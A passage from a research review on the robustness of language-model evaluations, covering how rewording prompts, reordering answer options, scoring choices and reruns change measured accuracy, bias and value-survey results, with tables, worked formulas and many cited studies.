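| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 94.7% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Rewording 1 | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rewording 2 | 27.8% | 91.9% |
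| Llama-3-8B | Rewording 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% |

The category figures come from a lenient parser that looks for a category name even in broken JSON. A strict parser would have found readable answers to both the base prompt and rewording 1 for only 31.1% of Qwen's items. Depending on how it handled the rest, it could have made Qwen seem no longer able to do the task, even though Qwen still chose the same category 94% of the time.

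Repeat controls show that chance did not cause these failures. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times, Qwen produced readable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of items. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, was unstable even without rewording. Its category was stable across three runs of the unchanged base prompt for only 34% of items. It chose the same category under the base prompt and a rewording for only 20–35% of items, but much of that instability cannot be attributed to the change in wording.

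The other five models followed the format fairly well under all four prompts, so this kind of failure depends on the combination of model and wording. The models were small, and a 150-token limit may have cut some replies short.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, describe a similar failure at temperature 0. They rewrote 150 prompts in five ways each and gave them to five compact models. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered a rewritten version in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell outside the set of permitted answers entirely, but because the two figures add up to 100%, the 78% may include replies that named a wrong but permitted label. Task type predicted the failure better than model choice did.

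Format failures matter in their own right when another program has to read the reply. In a test of knowledge or judgment, they are a fault in the measurement, so researchers should count unreadable replies separately instead of scoring them as wrong.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have often mistaken scoring failures for sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two scoring methods. The older one, log-likelihood scoring, takes the option the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would not have written it. The other uses a second language model to judge whether the full reply matches the correct answer.

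The choice made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A different judge gave nearly the same results.

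As an alternative to a judge, Hua and colleagues used a rule-based parser for the MATH benchmark. The parser simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965.

These results are strong evidence about average scores, but individual answers varied more in the same work's human check. For each of the six benchmarks, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness changed at least once between templates for 27% of questions overall, and for 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, it changed for 14% of the sampled questions, although average accuracy hardly moved. The changes largely cancelled out, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' refusal scores. Some may also be ordinary run-to-run variation.

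The templates also varied only the instructions, the option labels and the request for an answer, not the questions themselves. Hua and colleagues therefore tested a milder change than Faghih and colleagues did, and the two sets of results are compatible. In the accessibility data too, models rank almost the same by accuracy on the original wording as by average accuracy over all wordings.

Scoring failures can't easily explain the TruthfulQA results in that data. Several judge models graded the open-ended answers, and the researchers kept a formulation only if the judges agreed on every model's answer. Scoring failures could more easily explain the MMLU results, because the researchers extracted the chosen option from the text of the reply.

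### Whether the effect fades as models improve

Rewording a question should be less likely to change a model's answer when the model knows the answer well. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets under 24 configurations, and counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed. A model's average performance on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in its robustness. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, performance was 95–97% and robustness was 81–94%.

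Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline in which every configuration has the same independent chance of success. For IMDB, the baseline predicts full agreement on only 33–54% of reviews. But it assumes that all reviews are equally hard. If a model's errors are concentrated on a few difficult reviews, full agreement will be more common than the baseline predicts, even if wording matters. The comparison therefore shows that errors cluster, but it doesn't show that wording has stopped mattering.

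Their configurations also include changes of temperature, different worked examples and random strings added to the prompt, so the results combine robustness to wording with features of the decoding contract. Models that perform similarly can still differ in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within 1 point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%.

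Faghih and colleagues' data allow a more direct test because they include results from before and after two kinds of improvement. One is moving to the next larger model in the same family, and the other is switching on "thinking" in Qwen3 models, which makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows the average share of questions that a model got right in some wordings but not all.

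| Benchmark | Before and after a step up in size | Before and after switching on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0% → 16.8% | 25.9% → 19.1% |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% → 18.6% | 27.2% → 20.4% |
| BFCL | 30.1% → 23.5% | 29.5% → 32.3% |
| MMLU | 38.8% → 34.3% | 34.7% → 48.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.6% → 54.4% | 56.0% → 56.1% |

Larger models were steadier on mathematics, where they were close to answering everything correctly. On TruthfulQA, they answered more questions correctly, but the share of mixed results barely changed. Thinking made MMLU results less steady and lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points, although trouble extracting answers from the longer replies may account for part of that.

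So sensitivity to wording fades on tasks that a model has nearly mastered, but fades much less on harder ones. That partly supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness. But even on GSM8K, the median model scored 93.8% in the original wording and got only 77.8% of questions right in every wording. High accuracy limits how unstable a model's answers can be, but a researcher who needs every answer to stay the same across wordings still has to test for that.

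All this evidence about correctness comes from smaller or older models. The newest model in Faghih and colleagues' comparison is GPT-5.4-Mini, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models. The leading models of late 2026 are probably about equally accurate on grade-school mathematics under any sensible wording, but these studies did not measure how those models behave on questions near the limit of their ability.

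### A finding that survived rewording

Researchers can also reword an instruction to see whether its effect depends on the exact phrase. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found that certain instructions make models reason at much greater length when they fix bugs. One instruction asked the model to propose several distinct approaches and compare their trade-offs before choosing one. Others asked it to think very deeply or to be absolutely certain.

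They then wrote four versions of each instruction and tested them on three models and six tasks, with three repetitions. Every version increased the amount of reasoning on every model. Control prompts of the same length left it almost unchanged, at 0.96 to 1.05 times the usual amount, so the extra words alone did not cause the increase.

The size of the effect was much less stable than its direction. Asking for several approaches multiplied the reasoning by 3.0 in the most concise version and by 6.7 in a wordy one. Moving the instruction from the start of the prompt to the end reduced the multiplier from 5.2 to 4.3. Weinberger and Hozez can therefore claim that asking for several approaches makes these models reason more on such tasks, but a single multiplier would describe only one phrasing.

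### Who decides that two wordings mean the same

Every flip rate for wording depends on a judgment that the wordings are equivalent, and even careful people can get that wrong. Maiti and Chowdhury intended their four prompts to impose identical requirements. Their base prompt requires the field for telling phrases to be "a list of exactly three items", and rewording 2 also asks for a list. Rewordings 1 and 3, the two prompts under which Qwen's JSON broke down, ask for three distinct phrases and never use the word "list". In the example they print, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make them a list.

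The missing word may well explain part of Qwen's failure, in which case the model was responding to a real difference in the instructions. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B failed under rewording 2, which has the word, and did well under rewording 3, which lacks it.

Rewordings by ordinary people raise the same problem. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a model decides when to look up documents before it answers. Twelve people rewrote 600 questions, twice each. On one set of questions requiring several facts, the accuracy of the model QwQ-32B fell from 59.2% with the original wording to 43.4% with the human rewrites. Deliberate spelling mistakes lowered it slightly less, to 45.8%.

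Some of that drop may be due to the rewrites rather than the model. One original question asks which of two films "has the director born earlier", so the correct answer is a film. A human rewrite of it begins "Who was born first", which asks for a person. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the original answer, so a system that correctly named the director without mentioning the film would have been marked wrong.

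Some changes keep the facts of a question and add a signal about the expected reply. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, added agreement-seeking phrases to yes/no questions, and many models became more likely to answer "Yes". "Canberra is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" has the same correct answer as the neutral question, so in a test of knowledge a changed answer is an error. In a probe of opinions, the phrase may count as pressure from the speaker, and a researcher would have to decide in advance whether that pressure should be allowed to affect the answer. Takayama and colleagues also found models particularly vulnerable when a word is replaced with its antonym. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" normally reverses the correct answer, so a consistent model has to change its reply, and a program that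 checks for identical replies would get the result backwards.

Researchers can reduce these risks by defining equivalence for their probe, for instance as two wordings having the same correct answer and imposing the same format. Having at least two people judge each pair would show how often people disagree about whether the wordings are equivalent. Publishing every wording lets readers find slips like the missing "list".

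Even with a perfect set of equivalent wordings, evaluators must decide how much weight to give each one. Jang and colleagues found that people's rewrites were considerably shorter than those a model produced, so a set written entirely by a model may under-represent the way people type. Faghih and colleagues give every tested formulation equal weight but suggest weighting each by how often people use it. With equal weights, a model that succeeds on 5 of 10 wordings has an estimated accessibility of 0.5, but if people use those five wordings 90% of the time, they will get a correct answer 90% of the time.

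## Changing the order of the answers

Reordering the answer options leaves every word unchanged, so it avoids most of the disagreement that rewording can cause about whether a question still means the same thing. It doesn't suit a few questions, because "None of the above" makes little sense at the top of a list and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" has a natural order. For most other questions, the order of the options should not affect the answer.

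Park and Lee (2026) give an example in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* where reordering the options changes the model's answer. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model correctly chose A, heat. They then reordered the options so that electrical, solar and light took slot A in turn. The model chose A every time, with 56–68% of the probability on that slot. If they had only rerun the original question, the model would have seemed to know the answer.

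### How the first slot can decide the answer

Take a question with two options, X and Y. Let *u* be the amount by which the model scores X above Y because of what the options say, and let *b* be the score advantage of whichever option comes first. X's lead over Y is then

X first: u + b

X second: u − b

Greedy decoding picks X whenever this lead is positive. With *u* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.0, the lead is 1.4 when X comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, so the model picks X in the first case and Y in the second. Rerunning either order gives the same answer, because *u* and *b* don't change. The answer depends on the order whenever *b* is larger than *u* in absolute value. If *u* were 3 and *b* were still 1.0, the model would pick X in both orders.

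Averaging the two leads cancels the slot advantage and gives *u*, which is (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4. Half the difference between them is the slot advantage, (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0. These calculations need the model's scores or probabilities. A researcher who sees only the two greedy answers, one X and one Y, can conclude only that the slot mattered more than the content.

Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging scores. At temperature 1, leads of 1.4 and −0.6 give X probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, which average 0.58. Averaging the leads first gives 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The two methods nearly agree here, but with b = 5 the average probability would be 0.50, and the model's preference for X would seem to have vanished.

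Any two leads can be split into a *u* and a *b*, so this model can be tested only by assuming that *b* is the same across many questions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka doubted this assumption in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024), an early study of option order. They found that reordering the options could produce performance gaps of roughly 13% to 85%. They suggested that answers change when a language model is unsure between its leading options and also favors certain positions, which can vary by question.

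Ok and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty on 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. They recorded the gap in probability between the two leading options in the original order, then checked which questions the models answered differently in other orders. In a typical combination of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. This fits the derivation, in which a small *u* is easy to overturn, but the association does not prove that uncertainty causes the changes.

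More accurate models also flip less, with a correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across the combinations. Part of this is arithmetic, because a question whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one order. A model that averages 95% accuracy over four orders gives wrong answers 5% of the time, so at most 4 × 5% = 20% of its questions can flip. The correlation was almost as strong among four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect.

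### Separating the slot from the letter

Changing "A. Yes" and "B. No" to "A. No" and "B. Yes" changes both the position and the letter of each answer. A model that keeps answering "A" may therefore favour the first position, the letter A, or both. To separate these effects, researchers can also list B before A, as in "B. Yes" followed by "A. No".

| Layout | X's lead over Y | With u = 0.4, b = 0.2, c = 0.8 |
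|---|---|---|
| A. X, then B. Y | u + b + c | 1.4 |
| A. Y, then B. X | u − b − c | −0.6 |
| B. X, then A. Y | u + b − c | −0.2 |
| B. Y, then A. X | u − b + c | 1.0 |

The leads in the top two rows match those in the earlier example, where the slot had all the influence, so an ordinary swap cannot show whether a model follows the slot or the letter. Across all four layouts, X's average lead is 1.2 when it carries the letter A and −0.4 when it carries B. Half the difference, 0.8, is the letter advantage. The same calculation for first and second place gives a slot advantage of 0.2.

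A list that starts with B may itself cause a model to make errors. It is simpler to remove the letters and ask for the text of the option, which eliminates the letter effect but not any effect of the option's position in the list.

Zheng and colleagues studied the letter effect in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024) and traced much of the problem to a built-in preference for certain letters as tokens, alongside slot effects that varied with the model and the task. Ok and colleagues always gave slot 1 the letter A, slot 2 the letter B and so on, so their results combine the two effects. A researcher who only wants to remove the bias doesn't need to separate them, since averaging the two ordinary layouts cancels *b* and *c* together. Separating them matters for explaining the bias or trying to remove it by changing the labels.

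### Reversal, rotation and full permutation

A question with two options has only two orders. With more options, researchers have to choose which orders to test. Counterbalancing means using a set of orders in which each option appears in each position equally often.

| Method | Orders of K options | K = 4 | K = 10 | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 2 | 2 | Early against late slots |
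| Cyclic rotation | K | 4 | 10 | Every slot |
| Full permutation | K! | 24 | 3,628,800 | Every slot and every arrangement of the other options |

For a test of 1,000 four-option questions, these methods need 2,000, 4,000 and 24,000 calls to the model.

Reversal presents the list once forwards and once backwards, and the scores are averaged. This cancels a preference that changes by equal steps down the list. Suppose the four slots add 3, 1, −1 and −3 to an option's score. An option that moves from the first slot to the last gets a total of 3 − 3 = 0, and one that moves from the second to the third gets 1 − 1 = 0. Reversal only halves a preference for the first slot alone. If the slots add 3, −1, −1 and −1, the options at the ends get a total of 3 − 1 = 2 and those in the middle get −1 − 1 = −2. Averaged over the two orders, the end options still have an advantage of 2 over the middle ones,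 compared with the original gap of 4 between the first slot and the others.

Cyclic rotation moves every option along by one slot and sends the last one to the front. Over a full cycle, each option appears in each slot once, so any fixed slot advantage cancels. However, each option follows the same one in every rotation except when it comes first. In the radiator question, for example, "light" comes straight after "heat" unless "light" is first. If a model's choice depends partly on how an option compares with the one before it, rotation will not balance that effect.

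Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks in all 24 answer orders to see what testing only the four rotations misses. On average, the model's answer changed at least once across the four rotations on 37.7% of questions, and across all 24 orders on 47.2%. About one in ten questions with stable answers across the rotations flipped in another, equally balanced set of four orders. A claim that an answer survives reordering therefore applies only to the orders tested. The rotations were enough for comparing models, because flip rates from four orders and from 24 ranked the model-benchmark combinations almost identically.

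A flip rate can only rise as researchers add orders, just as the share of mixed results rises with the number of wordings. Two studies that report flip rates of 10% and 20% may have found the same sensitivity if the first used two orders and the second four.

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a method that needs fewer model calls. It tests a small sample of questions in several orders, estimates how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of content, and divides that preference out of the answers to the remaining questions. For 1,000 four-option questions and a 5% sample, it needs 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls.

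Giving each question one random order takes the least computation. Over a large test, the correct answer then appears in each position about equally often, but the researcher doesn't learn which of the model's answers would have changed in a different order.

### Stable totals that hide order effects

Randomising the order of the answers can still leave a large slot effect in the score. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) studied whether models understand what a message asks them to do. For each of 6,629 quiz questions, five open models had to choose the description that matched the request. The options were the intended task, a similar but different task (such as giving a thing's category instead of its name), and "None of these/unclear". Each model saw six versions of this multiple-choice probe for every question, with different wording and a random order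 of options, at temperature 0.

The scores were highly repeatable. Five runs of the whole test gave average error rates within 0.07 percentage points of each other on each of the six datasets. These averages don't show whether individual answers changed between runs. The table shows how the error rate depended on where the intended task appeared.

| Model | First | Second | Last | All positions |
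|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Nemotron | 3.1% | 4.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |

Nemotron seems biased against the last option, which it chose in 25.8% of probes, compared with about a third for the other models. Under each of the six wordings, its error rate was 18.5–31.0% when the intended task came last and 1.7–4.7% when it came first or second. A researcher could have run the test many times, or averaged over all six wordings, without noticing that the overall error rate of 10.7% depended on the order of the options.

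Randomising the order did not remove the effect either. The intended task came last about a third of the time, so Nemotron's overall error rate is the average of its rates for the three positions. Averaging can cancel the advantage a position gives to a score, but when answers are marked right or wrong, the average still includes every mistake the position caused.

The effect also changes which model looks worst. Nemotron has the highest error rate overall, but on the probes that list the intended task first or second, Mistral is worst at 5.5% and Nemotron falls to 3.8%. Even that 3.8% may understate Nemotron's error rate, because a wrong option is last in these probes, and a model that avoids the last slot is then more likely to be right.

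In other cases, the total barely changes even though many individual answers do. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) tested a safety-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B on KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. Each question described a situation involving two people but left out the information needed to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". Han ran 1,402 questions in all three rotations at temperature 0.

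The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, 95.4% when it came second, and 95.2% when it came third. On 7.8% of the questions, it switched between "unknown" and naming a person depending only on the order. Yet using a single fixed rotation would have put the overall rate of "unknown" answers off by just 0.21 percentage points, because switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

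An error that small can still change whether a model passes. Before the test, Han had set a pass mark of 93% "unknown" answers. In a second test with 8,139 questions, Han gave each question one rotation of its answers, chosen by a fixed rule, and repeated the test with ten different rules. The rate of "unknown" answers ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the same model failed eight times and passed twice. The standard deviation was 0.17 points. If 7.8% of the questions flipped independently, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 points.

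Han's totals changed very little when unchanged tests were rerun. In one, the share of answers that matched a stereotype changed by 0.013 points. But those controls compared totals, so they can't show how many of the 7.8% would have switched in a rerun with nothing changed.

### What letter counts can and cannot show

Many researchers look for option bias by counting how often a model picks each letter, but models with equally uneven counts can differ in how many of their answers depend on the order. In a fully balanced test with four options, an unbiased model would pick each letter 25% of the time. Two hypothetical models could each pick A 32.5% of the time. The first gives the same answer in every rotation on 90% of the questions and always picks A on the other 10%. The second changes its answer with the order on 40% of the questions, but picks A on only 43.75% of its attempts at them.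 The order therefore affects four times as many of the second model's answers.

Ok and colleagues proved the general rule behind this example. A question whose answer never changes puts exactly one vote on each letter over a full rotation, so only the questions that flip can make the counts uneven. If *F* is the flip rate, *f* the share of all answers that fall on each letter and *g* the share among questions that flip, then

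std(f) = F × std(g)

where std is the standard deviation across letters. Among their real results, Qwen2.5-72B on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test had nearly the same std(f) with opposite combinations of *F* and std(g).

The flip rate can even fall while the letter counts become more uneven, or rise while they become more even. Ok and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and found such opposite changes in about one in six comparisons where both changes were statistically clear. A study of how many answers depend on the order should therefore report the flip rate itself.

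### Reordering compared with rerunning

Flip rates for option order need a repeat control, just as those for wording do. For their open models, Ok and colleagues took the letter with the highest probability and assumed that a rerun would give the same one. For three closed OpenAI models, they dropped that assumption and asked each of 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, plus a second time in the original order.

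| Model | Answer changed between two runs of the same order | Answer changed between two different orders | Answer changed anywhere in four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

For two of the three models, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did. The third, GPT-6 Luna, changed its answer about 4 percentage points more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated.

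The right-hand column is not comparable with the repeat rate, because four runs have more chances to disagree than two. If all of GPT-6 Luna's instability came from questions on which it chose between two answers at random, with equal probability, in each run, two runs would disagree on half of those questions. A repeat rate of 16.8% would then mean that 33.6% of all questions were unstable. Four runs would fail to agree on 87.5% of the unstable questions, so the model would appear to flip on about 29% of all questions even if the order stayed the same.

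Rerunning only the original order can also hide a real effect. If a model picks X with probability 0.5 in the original order and 0.9 in the reversed order, two runs of the original order disagree 50% of the time. A run of the original order and a run of the reversed order also disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), so the comparison shows no effect of order, even though reversing the order raised the probability of X by 40 percentage points.

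Rerunning the reversed order solves the problem. Two of those runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average repeat rate is 34%, and the excess from reordering is 16 points. With two options and independent runs, this excess always equals the square of the change in probability:

disagreement between orders − average disagreement within orders = (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 0.4² = 0.16. Ok and colleagues repeated only the original order, so their results for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra don't rule out an order effect, but they show that a flip rate alone can't establish one.

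Researchers who study language models as judges adopted this distinction early. A judge model reads two replies and picks the better one, and its verdict may depend on which reply comes first. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues scored repetition stability separately from position consistency. Repetition stability is agreement between repeated runs of the same comparison, and position consistency is how often the verdict stays the same when the replies are swapped. They also recorded which position a judge favoured. Verdicts were less consistent when the two replies were close in quality, as the derivation predicts for a small *u*. The favoured position could reverse between tasks, so a slot advantage measured on one task may have the wrong sign on another.

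### A case where order mattered less than rerunning

Some answers change less when the order of the options changes than when the same question is repeated. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes/no questions about ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. They asked each model eleven questions about each of nine communities in two languages, and ran each of the 396 combinations three times at temperature 0.

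All three answers agreed in 331 combinations, or 83.6%. The rate ranged from 71.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese to 98.0% for GPT-5.1 in English. Sun and colleagues then changed the instruction from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" and ran the new version once. The answer stayed the same in 328 of the 331 stable combinations.

This is good evidence that the order of the two words had little effect on those 331 combinations. Ordinary variation between runs could account for all three changes. But the 99.1% does not apply to all 396 combinations, because leaving out the 65 unstable ones also left out the questions where order was most likely to matter. If an answer changes between identical runs because "Yes" and "No" are nearly tied, then *u* is close to zero and even a small slot advantage can decide the answer.

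The change was also mild, because the options had no letters and the model had to write "Yes" or "No" in either case. A preference for the letter A therefore could not affect the result, and a model that passes this test might still favour the first option in a lettered list. To measure the effect on every question, Sun and colleagues could have run the "No or Yes" version three times on all 396 combinations, then compared how often answers differed between runs of the same version with how often they differed between the two versions.

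### What averaging over orders improves

Researchers who can't prevent an order effect can combine the answers from several orders. Ok and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on questions with at least three options. One was PriDe, and the other ran each question with the options in forward and reverse order, multiplied each option's two probabilities and chose the option with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding scores, so this is the same calculation that recovered *u* in the two-option example.

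| Method | Accuracy gap between the best and worst slot for the correct answer | Pairs of models that change rank between orders | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Forwards × backwards | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
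| PriDe, then forwards × backwards | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

Both methods roughly halved the accuracy gap. PriDe redistributed the unstable answers among the options but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining the forward and backward runs removed about a third of the flips, so fewer pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. A researcher ranking models would therefore benefit more from running each question in both orders than from using PriDe.

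About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong answer, usually the one the model had already chosen most often, so not all of the extra stability was an improvement. Researchers should therefore report accuracy next to the flip rate when a question has a correct answer. They should also not treat a flip rate of zero after a majority vote over a fixed set of orders as evidence about the model, because the vote returns one answer per question by design.

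Averaging can also correct a model's stated confidence. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) evaluated JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one task, models judged which of two people's explanations of how interest rates rise and fall was more knowledgeable. Denney and DiGiuseppe had JEV judge every pair in both orders and separately repeated some requests to test reliability.

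Denney and DiGiuseppe then compared JEV's calibration with that of GPT-6 Luna. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. When they ran each question only once, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were worse calibrated than JEV's on all eight reading tasks. On the survey comparisons, the gap disappeared once they averaged the probabilities over both answer orders.

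The two-option model suggests why. If a language model gives whichever explanation comes first a probability of 0.99, swapping the order reverses its verdict, and each explanation averages 0.5 across the two orders. Some of GPT-6 Luna's overconfidence on those pairs probably came from the order of the explanations. Repeating the evaluation in the same order would have returned similarly extreme probabilities and made them look trustworthy.

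## Probes of values and political opinions

Questions about values or politics have no answer key, unlike factual questions. If rewording a question about the death penalty changes a model's answer from "agree" to "disagree", a researcher can't tell which answer, if either, is the model's view.

Researchers often treat consistency as evidence that a model holds a view. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defends its use of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, partly on the grounds that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. Agreement between questionnaires is stronger evidence than agreement between reruns, but a response bias that affects every questionnaire can produce both kinds of agreement.

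One such habit is agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with human samples on 29 questionnaires. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with statements worded in the other, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. Models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the opposite set too, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81.

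Repeatability also only weakly predicts whether a judgment will stay the same when the answer format changes. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between instability across repeats and disagreement across formats on moral questions in several languages. This figure is exploratory because the two measures used some of the same replies.

### Early results that depended on the format

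In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 earlier works that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts.

The researchers then ran their own tests at temperature 0. Without an instruction to choose, three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. To get usable answers, the researchers had to demand that the model pick one of the four options, with a warning such as "or I will lose my job".

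Keeping that demand in place, they worded the opening question in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "opinion". GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each moved by about 3 units, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump there. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14.

When the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of picking options, the majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. It never changed in the other direction. This suggests that the format itself shifted the answers, because changes of opinion would be unlikely to all go the same way.

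A model's survey answers may not reliably show whose opinions it shares. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. Many models favoured the option labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over answer orders, the models without instruction training divided their probability almost evenly among the options, whatever the question.

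A model whose answers split evenly can still appear closer to some groups than to others. Suppose one group divides 55–45 on a question and another divides 80–20. A model that divides 50–50 is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, so it seems to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found across several surveys that models consistently resembled the groups whose answers were closest to even.

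Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that a model's expressed preferences can depend on whether the response scale includes a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in different countries. It chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons on a five-point scale with that option in the middle, but ranked the countries on a four-point scale without it.

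The forced ranking could reflect a slight preference that does not show when GPT-4o can choose a neutral option, or it could be a by-product of the forced format. Repeating either version would not show which explanation is right. A researcher can report how GPT-4o chooses when it has to, but needs more evidence to claim that it values lives unequally.

### The cultural-map study

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map comes from reruns and how much from wording. The map uses survey answers to place countries on two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. Tao and colleagues had earlier placed GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

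Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models the map's ten survey items, on topics such as trust, national pride, religion and abortion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. Each model answered every item ten times under one fixed prompt with different seeds, and once under each of 30 system prompts (instructions given before the question). Each system prompt paired one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a standard, friendly or combative tone.

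Write r for the numerical answer of model *m* to question *q*. The three spreads are standard deviations:

σ_seed(m, q) = std of r(m, q, s) over the 10 seeds *s*

σ_prompt(m, q) = std of r(m, q, v) over the 30 prompt variants *v*

σ_culture(q) = std of the models' mean answers to *q*

The noise-to-signal ratio compares the first two with the third:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)) / σ_culture(q)

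A ratio above 1 means that a model's answers vary more with the seed and prompt than average answers vary between models. When it is, Nguyen and Ahmad consider a single reading of the model too noisy to interpret. The table gives six examples, with the number of usable replies used to calculate each spread.

| Model and item | σ_seed (replies of 10) | σ_prompt (replies of 30) | σ_culture | Ratio |
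|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, abortion | 0.00 (10) | 0.00 (30) | 1.46 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0.00 (10) | 1.23 (30) | 2.16 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, national priorities | 0.00 (10) | 1.04 (30) | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| Mistral-7B, importance of God | 2.26 (8) | 3.74 (18) | 1.90 | 3.16 |
| AceGPT-7B, abortion | 4.12 (5) | 3.97 (9) | 1.46 | 5.56 |
| AceGPT-7B, respect for authority | 0.00 (3) | 0.00 (15) | 0.59 | 0.00 |

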